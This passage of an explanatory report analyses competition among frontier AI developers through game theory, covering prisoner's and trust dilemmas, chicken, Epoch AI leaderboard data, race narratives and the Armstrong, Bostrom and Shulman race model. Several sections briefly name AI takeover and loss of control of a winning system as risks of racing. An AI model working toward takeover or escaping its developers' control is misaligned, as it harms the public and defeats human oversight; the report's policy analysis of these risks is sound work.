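# How competition shapes what an AI developer should do

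## Why no single developer controls the outcome

The most capable AI models come from a small group of companies that compete for customers, researchers, chips and money. Nearly all of these companies are in the United States or China, whose governments are also rivals. In this report, a developer is an organisation that trains AI models, and a frontier developer is one that trains models at or near the most capable level. Competition between developers can affect safety because precautions take time and money, and a developer that spends more on them may fall behind one that spends less. Much of the vocabulary for this problem comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

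People often confuse the question of which joint plan would be best for everyone, if everyone followed it, with the question of what one developer should do, given that it decides only its own conduct. Someone can think, without contradicting themselves, that the whole industry should test its models for longer and that their own company would achieve nothing by doing so alone, though they may be wrong.

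### A small example

Take two developers, A and B, each with a nearly finished model. Each can release now or spend three more months on testing. The market is worth 100 and they split it evenly if they release at the same time. If only one of them tests, the other gets there first and takes 80. Every untested release also brings some risk of a serious accident, which would hurt both companies through lost customers and emergency regulation. Call the expected damage 20 to each company for each untested release. (The numbers are invented.)

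If both developers test, each ends up with 50. If neither does, each gets 50 from the market but loses 40 to expected damage, which leaves 10. So if they decide together, both should test.

If B tests, A gets 50 by testing and 60 (80 less 20) by releasing at once. If B releases at once, A gets nothing (20 less 20) by testing and 10 by releasing at once. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by skipping the tests. The same is true for B, so both skip them and get 10 each.

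A has an incentive to skip the tests because it doesn't count B's losses. By skipping them, A gains 30 of market share and takes on 20 of expected damage. B loses the same 30 and takes on another 20. The market share moves from B to A, so the two companies together are worse off by the 40 of expected damage.

The conflict also goes away if the head start is worth 15 instead of 30. Skipping the tests then leaves A worse off by 5, so A tests for purely selfish reasons and the two questions have the same answer. Competition makes the answers differ only when being first is worth more to a developer than the part of the damage it bears itself.

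The problem can arise even if A isn't greedy. Suppose its staff care mostly about the public and think B is careless. They may still worry that three months of testing would give B's untested model most of the market without making the public any safer. Whether that worry is justified depends on facts about B, so even a developer with excellent motives has to ask the second question.

### The basic terms

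A *best response* is the choice that best serves an actor's aims, given what the others do. In the example, if B releases without testing, A's best response is to do the same. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone, such as A and B both skipping the tests. An equilibrium can therefore last even if every actor dislikes it.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. For example, criminals might use a model to break into the computers of a hospital that never bought it. *Free-riding* means benefiting from others' work without contributing, as when a developer leaves research on safe training to its rivals and copies what they publish. In a *collective action problem*, each actor does what is best for itself given what the others do, but all of them like the result less than one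 they could reach together. Frontier developers have this problem if they would all prefer an industry with longer testing but each ships early anyway.

The economist Mancur Olson gave the last idea its classic statement in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest often fail to act on it because each of them benefits whether or not they help. He expected small groups to do better than large ones, which is mildly encouraging for an industry with so few leading companies. *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), by the economist Thomas Schelling, describes sensible individual choices that add up to results nobody wanted.

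The social theorist Jon Elster drew a strict definition from Schelling's work, under which each person gains by refusing to cooperate regardless of what the others do. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) loosened it in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, requiring only that each gains by refusing given what it expects the others to do. This includes cases where a developer would be happy to test for longer and holds back only because it expects its rivals not to.

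### What lies outside a developer's control

In data up to June 2026 from the research organisation Epoch AI, at least nine developers had a model within 13 points of the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on it.

| Developer | Country | Best-scoring model by June 2026 | Can anyone download it? | Score |
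|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | No | 161.3 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Fable 5 | No | 161.0 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 155.1 |
| Meta AI | United States | Muse Spark | No | 154.6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | No | 153.2 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | Yes | 152.7 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 151.4 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | 149.7 |
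| xAI | United States | Grok 4.3 Beta | No | 148.9 |

The gap between first and second place in that table means very little, because Epoch's uncertainty ranges for the two models overlap almost completely.

First place also changes hands often. OpenAI's GPT-4 held it for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From then until June 2026, 17 models took the top spot, with a median stay of about seven weeks. None of them lasted 100 days. The lead changed less often between companies, because some models replaced another from the same company, as OpenAI's o1 did when it overtook o1-mini in December 2024. Epoch counts any rise in the top score, however slight, as a change of leader, and says that some stays would be moderately longer if only statistically significant differences counted.

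By September 2026 the order had changed again. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra 167 to 164. Which developer is ahead therefore depends on what is measured, and a developer should check that it is ahead before trying to protect its lead.

Open-weight models trail the leaders. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a copy, and nobody can recall a copy once it is out. Epoch AI measured how far these models trail closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the overall leader was not significantly better.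 The gap averaged four months, or six if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the older leader. By the looser method, the gap was three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so it has widened slightly.

The real gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones is probably somewhat larger than the measured one. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and the leading closed developers don't always release their best models. The gap may also vary by skill. In October 2026, Epoch estimated that the lag in cyber capabilities was six to seven months. Still, unless the gap widens a good deal, a frontier developer that withholds a capability can expect something close to it to be free to download within a year.

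AI developers also depend on chip suppliers and investors. Epoch AI's chip sales figures show that the AI computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. By April 2026, five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, owned more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If a developer rents its chips from one of them, that company can rent the same chips to someone else. Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI, and investors who commit that much expect growth.

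Governments have reasons of their own to want fast progress. China's State Council said in 2017 that the country should be a world leader in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the United States cut off much of China's access to advanced chips, and the first line of its 2025 AI Action Plan says the United States is in a race for global dominance. The US Department of Defense asked Congress for roughly $800 million for AI in 2021 and $1.8 billion in 2024. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article that collects these facts, also describes officials who moved between government, think tanks and the companies, so state and company interests are not clearly separate.

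Governments don't control the outcome either. The Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip thinks that no state except the United States and China can secure independent access to every layer of AI technology, however much it spends. Researchers at the Bennett School in Cambridge (2026) point out that any national system of data centres, power and networks needs traded components, some so specialised that only a few manufacturers worldwide make them.

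### Why competing companies usually sell fairly safe products

Competition plainly doesn't always ruin safety. Drug companies gain a lot by reaching the market early, yet people can mostly trust what a pharmacy sells them. Anyone describing AI competition has to explain why AI would be different from drugs.

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, begin with the usual incentives for companies to make safe products. Customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones pay more for the safe ones, and a company that sells a dangerous product loses sales and reputation. Liability law makes companies pay for some of the harm they cause. Regulation sets a minimum safety standard and penalizes companies that fall below it. In the example of A and B, all of these raise the damage that a developer expects to bear itself if it skips the tests, which starts at 20. Once that number passes 30, the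 developer does better by testing, and competition stops being a problem for safety.

When companies compete, their collective action problems can benefit the public. Companies in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers gain from the lower prices. Antitrust law exists partly to keep companies from agreeing to end such competition. A safety race is different because it also harms people outside the industry.

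The paper gives several reasons why the usual incentives might be too weak for AI. One is that buyers can't see what they are buying. An airline passenger can't inspect the flight software, and the buyer of a large neural network is in a worse position, because even its developers find its decisions hard to explain. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a bad way to learn which are safe when failures might be catastrophic or irreversible.

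Developers also lack information. Nobody can test every input a model might receive, so a company can underinvest in safety because it sincerely believes its model is safe. A regulator that lacks the same information may be too strict or too lenient.

Another reason is that much of the harm would fall on third parties. In the paper's example, a company may want to build a facial recognition system that nobody can use to suppress political speech, but safeguards cost money, and the company gets little back for them if the law doesn't hold it responsible for misuse. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition for this reason. Even a company that is liable can't pay out more than it has, so it has little financial reason to distinguish between a disaster that would bankrupt it and one ten times worse.

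Good regulation might close these gaps, but Askell and colleagues doubted that it would be easy to achieve. Writing it takes detailed technical knowledge, it tends to arrive late, and AI companies can move to another country. They also worried that if one developer suddenly jumped years ahead of the rest, it could profit from its position before customers or courts had time to react, and that a lawsuit after a catastrophe would come too late to help.

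When incentives for safety are weak, competition can start a race to the bottom. One developer cuts its safety spending to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own spending to catch up. They all end up in roughly the same positions as if nobody had cut spending, but with riskier models. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile.

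Regulation has advanced only a little since 2019. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that his company supported. These transparency laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, which helps with the lack of information, but they don't set a minimum level of safety. Amodei now wants binding rules modelled on those for aircraft, with compulsory outside tests and a government power to block a release, and he worries that policy is already at least a year behind the technology. He runs one of the competing companies, and rules can favour the companies that help write them. But one would also expect a developer caught in a collective action problem to ask the state to bind it along with its rivals.

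### How much is it worth to be first?

Everything above assumes that a developer benefits from being first, which Askell and colleagues acknowledge is uncertain. In many industries the second company does better, because it can free-ride on the leader's research, knows more about what customers want, and faces fewer surprises from regulators. Askell and colleagues describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage.

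Epoch's figures have two opposing implications. If rivals match a new model within weeks, a head start of a few weeks may bring little benefit, and a developer gives up less than it fears by testing for longer. But Askell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse when the leaders are close together, because a small cut in safety is then enough to change who is in front. A company that is far ahead has less reason to make that cut.

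The disagreement is mostly about whether leads accumulate. AI development may be a continuing contest with no end point, in which case a developer that loses a month falls only a month behind. But if better models help build their successors, a small lead today could become a large one later, and being first would be worth far more than this year's sales. Developers held the lead only briefly in the period up to June 2026, which is some evidence that leads have not been growing so far. Leads could still start to grow, and a developer that believes they will has a reason to hurry now.

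### How talk of a race can help to create one

The way people talk about the contest can change it, because so much depends on what developers believe about the prize and about each other. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They examined risks including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

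The example of A and B shows how a story about a race could create a real one. With a head start worth 15, both companies test. If speeches and newspaper advertisements persuade both boards that it is worth 30, both skip the tests, even though only their beliefs have changed. A story can also change what developers expect of each other. A developer that would have matched a careful rival may stop being careful once it is sure that the rival is racing.

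Transformer gives examples of companies that stood to gain from such a story. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun a huge state project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. He said OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests before release warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

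Sources disagree about how wrong the story is. According to the article, China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI across the economy, and the government has made no concerted move to centralise computing power. Yet the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build AGI, and four of the nine developers in the table above are Chinese. oiip considers the contest between the two countries truly winner-takes-all. Both sides tend to claim more than the evidence supports. Chinese and American companies compete closely on model quality, but there is little public sign that the Chinese state is racing towards AGI in the way many people in Washington assume.

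The article isn't independent confirmation of the 2018 warning, because it draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. Ó hÉigeartaigh now calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. It is hard to measure how much talk of a race changes behaviour, since nobody can observe what the same companies and governments would have done without it. But there is some anecdotal evidence that it has an effect. When the US published its Action Plan in the summer of 2025, an AI conference was under way in Shanghai, and a Chinese participant at one of the meetings there said the plan's opening line had made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

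## Working out which game the developers are in

A developer can't choose its response to a rival until it knows which game they are in. Suppose a rival announces that it will release its next model two months early. If the developer does better by hurrying whatever its rivals do, the announcement changes nothing, because it should have been hurrying already. If hurrying only makes sense against a rival that hurries, the announcement is a reason to speed up, and a believable announcement of a delay would be a reason to slow down. If two rushed releases in the same month would ruin both companies, the developer should let the rival go first.

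### Three games with the same two choices

Two actors, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each actor likes racing alone best, then mutual restraint, then mutual racing, and likes holding back alone least.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

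A does better by racing whatever B does. If B doesn't race, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by not racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by not racing. The same is true for B, so they both race and get 2 each, though they could have had 3 each if neither had raced. The two companies with a head start worth 30 were in this game.

In a *trust dilemma*, or stag hunt, mutual restraint comes first, then racing alone, then mutual racing, then holding back alone.

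| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now do whatever it expects B to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and both actors prefer mutual restraint. The numbers in these two tables come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which uses the prisoner's dilemma for the view it opposes and the trust dilemma for its own.

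*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who steer at each other and die if neither swerves. Racing alone is best, then mutual restraint, then holding back alone, and mutual racing is the worst result of all. (The numbers here are invented.)

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In each equilibrium of chicken, one side races and the other gives way. Few writers on AI have argued that developers are playing this game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, matches chicken with brinkmanship, the prisoner's dilemma with capability races, and the stag hunt with the adoption of safe practices. On that view, one developer can be in several games at once, depending on the decision it faces.

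Two other games are less troublesome. In *harmony*, each side does best by holding back whatever the other does, as the two companies did when the head start was worth only 15. In *deadlock*, each side does best by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. They therefore have no joint problem to solve, though outsiders may object to the result.

### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

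According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who want their country to race usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that at least one rival is racing or probably will.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this kind of rivalry by defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a weight, ψ. Suppose racing adds 10 to a country's capability and ψ is 1.5. A country that races alone gains 10 in security, and one that holds back alone loses 15. If both race, each ends up 5 worse off than if neither had, which makes the rivalry a prisoner's dilemma.

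With ψ at 0.5, though, both countries gain 5 when both race, and the game is a deadlock. On this formula alone, mutual restraint beats mutual racing only if ψ is above 1, meaning that a gain in the rival's capability hurts more than an equal gain of one's own helps. That may be true of weapons that favour the attacker, but it seems unlikely for two companies selling coding assistants.

The formula also has no term for disaster. Racing raises a country's own capability and has no downside in the model, so it is the best choice whatever ψ is. The model therefore can't show that racing is still the best choice when it is dangerous, which is the point in dispute. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also starts from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage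 the other. Real rivals have more than two choices, and sabotage is one of them.

### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) ask what racing would be like if their opponents' premises were true. They assume that the first state to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly all mental work, gains a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states are rational, understand what is at stake and care most about their own survival.

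If ASI could neutralise a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have good reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. A racing state could avoid an attack if its rivals hadn't noticed the danger, but then it would have no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but a project that large is unlikely to stay secret. Or the rivals might hold off because they expected to win, in which case the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.

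A state that gets through all this gains a decisive advantage only if capabilities jump very quickly, which is when methods for controlling the system are most likely to fail. If those methods do work, a handful of people end up with overwhelming power over their own country, which conflicts with the aim of defending democracy.

Danger to the winner isn't enough on its own to stop a race. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks its own ASI project has a 10% chance of ending in loss of control. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States doesn't, and considers that as bad as losing control. So it builds. It would hold back if it became confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%. Its choice therefore depends on how far it trusts its rival, as expected in a trust dilemma.

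Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same game by changing three payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma above. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely: AI takeover, misuse, preventive war, a cascading breakdown of institutions and a gradual loss of human influence. Technical work on making AI do what its developers intend would directly remove only the takeover risk. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation can bring joint safety research and reduce the risk of war.

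The game becomes a trust dilemma only in the last step, when the benefits of cooperation are added. Before that, racing alone and mutual restraint are tied at 3, and racing is still better against a rival that races, so an actor never does worse by racing than by holding back. Many of the benefits of cooperation come from agreements that the rivals would still have to negotiate, so two developers that both happen to slow down without talking to each other may have payoffs closer to 3 than to 5.

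*The Selfish Moratorium*, by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues more cautiously that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve a state's self-interest under certain conditions. It treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

### How sure of its rival does a developer have to be?

In a trust dilemma, a developer needs to know the probability *p* that its rival will hold back. Suppose holding back brings a payoff of 5 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it races, an average of 5*p*. Racing brings 3 if the rival holds back and 1 if it races, an average of 1 + 2*p*. Holding back has the higher average when *p* is more than one-third.

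More generally, the threshold depends on what a developer loses by holding back when its rival races (here 1 − 0 = 1) and what it gains by holding back when its rival does too (here 5 − 3 = 2). It equals the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which here is 1/3.

| Change to the payoffs | Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual racing | Restraint alone | Rival must be this likely to hold back |
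|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Winning alone is worth more | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Winning alone is worth more still | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0 | 67% |
| Mutual racing is less dangerous | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Mutual racing is more dangerous | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| Falling behind hurts less | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 20% |
| Cooperation brings no extra benefit | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

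Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of only 11%, and conclude that checks on a rival could be far from perfect and still support cooperation. (Their published table is a trust dilemma only if the first number in each cell belongs to the column player. Read the usual way, it makes holding back best whatever the rival does.) Their conclusion follows from their numbers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against putting much weight on anything except the order of such payoffs. The order is enough to identify the game, but the threshold depends on the size of the differences, which nobody has measured.

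The calculation also assumes that the rival's choice doesn't depend on the developer's own. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it does, because racing can convince an opponent that it has to race too. If racing would make the rival certain to race, then racing is worth exactly 1, and holding back is better once *p* passes one-fifth.

### When one game turns into the other

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, worked out where the boundary lies. Their report for RAND, an American research organisation, models two identical countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated pace. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff A and the other gets a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is still first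 with probability *x*, which is less than one-half. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, the expected damage from accidents, misuse or war.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. This adds (0.5 − *x*)(A − B) to its expected payoff, but accelerating also subtracts *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a trust dilemma, which the paper calls a coordination game, if it is smaller.

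For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and *x* be 0.2. Accelerating alone is worth 0.3 × 60 = 18. With expected damage of 10 the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and with damage of 25 they are in a trust dilemma. Mutual acceleration remains an equilibrium in both, even if *c* is a thousand, because one country accelerating is enough to cause all of *c*. The second country adds no danger by joining in, and it regains its even chance of being first.

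Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the limits of their model, and relaxing it allows other games. In one example, the first racer creates one amount of danger, the second adds another, and each side bears the total. The gain from speeding up stays at 18.

| | Second racer adds less than 18 | Second racer adds more than 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **First racer brings less than 18** | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
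| **First racer brings more than 18** | Trust dilemma | Harmony |

A developer therefore needs to estimate both how much danger it would create by racing while others hold back and how much it would add by joining a race already under way. A single figure for "the risk of a race" isn't enough to tell these games apart.

The countries in the model also agree on how great the danger is, but real rivals may not. If Washington put *c* at 10 and Beijing put it at 25, Washington would accelerate whatever Beijing did. Beijing would expect this and accelerate too, so persuading only one side that racing is dangerous wouldn't be enough to prevent a race.

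### How much is at stake for the winner

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a simpler model in which the alternative to racing is that nobody builds superintelligence. A developer who builds it alone either wins or causes a disaster for everyone. If disaster is as bad as winning is good, building alone is the better choice as long as the chance of disaster is below 50%. That limit falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. If the chance of disaster is above the limit, the game is a trust dilemma.

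According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% or more. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the boundary is 10%, so their estimates are at or past it. Readers objected that winning might be worth more than the post supposes, since the winner could shape the whole future and might expect to live far longer. If winning were nine times as good as disaster is bad, the boundary would be 90%.

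In this model, the limit doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose, because nobody finishes second if both sides stop. In the RAND model, restraint only means a slower pace, so one country still comes second, and a worse second place makes racing more attractive. Fear of losing is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to a joint slowdown than to a joint stop, if both sides trust that the stop is real.

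Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that winning would be decisive. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone. A rival could steal the winning model, since experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, and only level five would stop a well-resourced state that had made theft a top priority. A rival could also train its own model on the winner's outputs, or sabotage the winner's data centres. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index also suggest that winning would not be decisive, though benchmark scores are a poor guide to military power.

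The essay *Winning Arms Races* adds that a lead is decisive only if the winner has a plan it is willing to carry out. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan for preserving America's nuclear supremacy was to bomb Moscow at once, but the United States was never going to do that. An AI developer that reached AGI first would also have to use its lead before the others caught up.

The usual reply is that leads will grow once AI systems speed up AI research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that this would also make it more likely that nobody controlled the leading system. They also worry that if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers will have half as long to study each generation of models while it is current. They concede that safety researchers benefit from studying advanced models, and that a slowdown would delay those models.

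Decisiveness and danger may rise together, as Katzke and Futerman argue, while Abraham and colleagues treat them as independent. If a faster jump in capability increases both the prize and the danger, it could move the game in either direction. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that nations will race even at a high risk of ruin, because they prefer a slim chance of survival to certain ruin for falling behind. This is a good reason to join a race that someone else will certainly run, but a weaker reason to start one.

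All these arguments also depend on how bad losing is compared with disaster. Katzke and Futerman treat domination by a rival as being as bad as extinction, which corresponds to the highest level of enmity in the best-known mathematical model of AI races, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that extinction is considerably worse. An actor that agrees with them might prefer to let a rival win if joining the race would add much danger, in which case the game is chicken or harmony.

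### Grace's argument that AI is not an arms race

Katja Grace, a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that comparing AI development to an arms race is misleading. In an ordinary arms race, one side could at least get ahead and win, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. She compared the developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because he thinks someone else might do it first, and less carefully.

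Grace restated the argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), pointing out that how fast companies go and whether speed benefits them are separate matters. People find it odd to deny that there is a race, because companies say they are racing and are plainly going fast. But several cities could be hauling wooden horses through their gates as fast as they can, each afraid that the others will get theirs in first, and their speed would not be evidence of whether any of the horses held treasure or enemy soldiers.

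The best-known reply comes from the writer Scott Alexander. He argues that a campaign to slow AI would mostly affect the United States and the most careful companies, so less careful developers would take the lead. He adds that coordinating the whole world looks very hard, particularly with large and hostile countries. Grace (2022) sets out this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* and answers that coordination often doesn't need an ambitious treaty. For example, people everywhere avoid eating sand because almost nobody gains by eating it. Grace also lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including human cloning and nuclear energy.

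Grace is right that developers' haste doesn't prove that haste benefits them. But a developer in a trust dilemma has a reason to race if its rivals race, whereas people who know that eating sand is bad for them don't start eating it because their neighbours do. Her examples are closest to harmony, which would require developers to believe that racing is bad for them even when others race, and many clearly don't believe that. In the thin-ice example, too, holding back is of little use once Bob is running, unless a second runner makes the ice much more likely to break.

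A reader of *AI as a Trojan horse race* distinguished an arms race from a contest that someone wins by crossing a line first. The reader thought AI was more like an arms race unless AI systems become very good at improving themselves, which is again the question of whether leads accumulate.

### When the players are companies

In most of these models, the players are states rather than companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments set the pace and their companies follow. A company that borrows a conclusion from such a model should check whether the payoffs fit its own situation.

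Coming second is different for a company, which may run out of money but won't be conquered. Its staff and shareholders will survive either way. An investor with stakes in two rivals may not mind much which wins, but founders and researchers may mind a great deal. Grace warned in Time that people chasing fame and fortune could care far more than the public whether Meta beats Microsoft. For the company itself, losing is rarely as bad as extinction, which weakens the argument for racing at any risk.

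A company also bears only part of the damage it causes, and Catalini and colleagues expect this to make it profitable to deploy AI systems that nobody has properly checked. In the earlier example, where accelerating alone was worth 18, if only 5 of the expected damage falls on each developer, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma even if the damage to the public is enormous.

Liability can change which game the developers are in. Suppose a court would make any developer that had raced pay for the harm. If the expected bill is between 13 and 18, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, because a developer no longer gains by racing when the others hold back, but still does better to race against another racer. If the bill is above 18, holding back is best whatever the others do. Harm that falls on every developer can't have this effect in the RAND model, however large it is, because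 a developer suffers it whether or not it joins the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability deters unsafe deployment even when the risk is existential. The design would still have to deal with bankruptcy.

Employees can resign, which limits how reckless or cautious a company can be. A developer that looks reckless may lose the people who worry about safety, and one that holds back may lose those who want to work on the most capable models. Katzke and Futerman expect that heavy secrecy, with isolated computers and intense surveillance, would also put off some of the best researchers, even in a government project.

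Companies within one country also differ from states in having a government above them. A law can penalize racing for every domestic developer at the same time, so none has to trust the others. That helps only with domestic rivals, and a government that thinks it is in a race may not want to slow its own companies.

There are also more than two companies. If a single racer is enough to spoil restraint for everyone, the one-third threshold applies to the chance that all of a developer's rivals hold back. A developer with eight rivals, as in the table above, then needs each of them to be about 87% likely to hold back, if they decide independently. At 85% each, the chance that all eight do so is only 27%, which is below the threshold. Agreement among the two or three leaders would be easier, provided the others are too far behind to spoil it.

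### Telling the games apart

Each game predicts different behaviour from a rival, if the rival understands its own interests.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It is sure that others are holding back** | Races | Holds back | Races |
| **It is sure that others are racing** | Races | Races | Holds back |
| **What it needs from an agreement** | Penalties for racing | Proof that others comply | A decision about who gives way |

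A prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma look the same while everyone is racing. They can be told apart only when a rival can see that others are holding back, which rarely happens. A developer therefore has to rely on smaller signs, such as what a rival did when it was comfortably ahead or when another company visibly delayed a release. A rival that asks for inspections and offers to accept them is behaving like a player in a trust dilemma, though it may just want to see inside other companies' laboratories. A rival that announces a release date it can't move, or signs contracts that make delay ruinous, may be playing chicken and trying to make the others back down.

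In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought states weren't racing, because governments were investing little in frontier models, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and many developers published their models' weights. Several Chinese companies still published theirs in 2026. These signs are decent evidence that governments weren't racing but much weaker evidence that companies weren't, because a company can give models away to win customers while competing as hard as it can.

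Developers are in a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma if each prefers a mutual pause to racing while the others pause. People often take "everyone would prefer a pause" as proof of a trust dilemma, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer a mutual pause to a race among all of them, and they break it anyway. Few companies or governments have had to say publicly whether they would rather pause together or race alone.

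The opposite mistake is to treat a trust dilemma as a guarantee that restraint is safe. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a developer that holds back while its rival races gets 0, just as it does in the prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what an actor should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what. They consider that certainty unrealistic.

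## Calculating how much safety competition takes away

The games above offer only two choices, but a developer usually has to decide how much testing to do and how many safeguards to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how far competition would lower both. Its model is simple enough to solve by hand, and later models change one or more of its assumptions.

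### The model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for all possible precautions. Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk.

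A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between the teams. A team doesn't care who wins if the enmity is 0, and finds a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster if it is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory.

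The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score. If this would save it three months, and differences in capability could put the teams up to six months apart, then µ is 2. If µ is close to 0, almost any team can overtake any other by cutting corners, and in equilibrium nobody takes precautions.

### When nobody knows who is ahead

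In the first case, no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. This can happen when a developer knows its budget and staff well but has little idea how hard the problem is or which approach will solve it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this situation.

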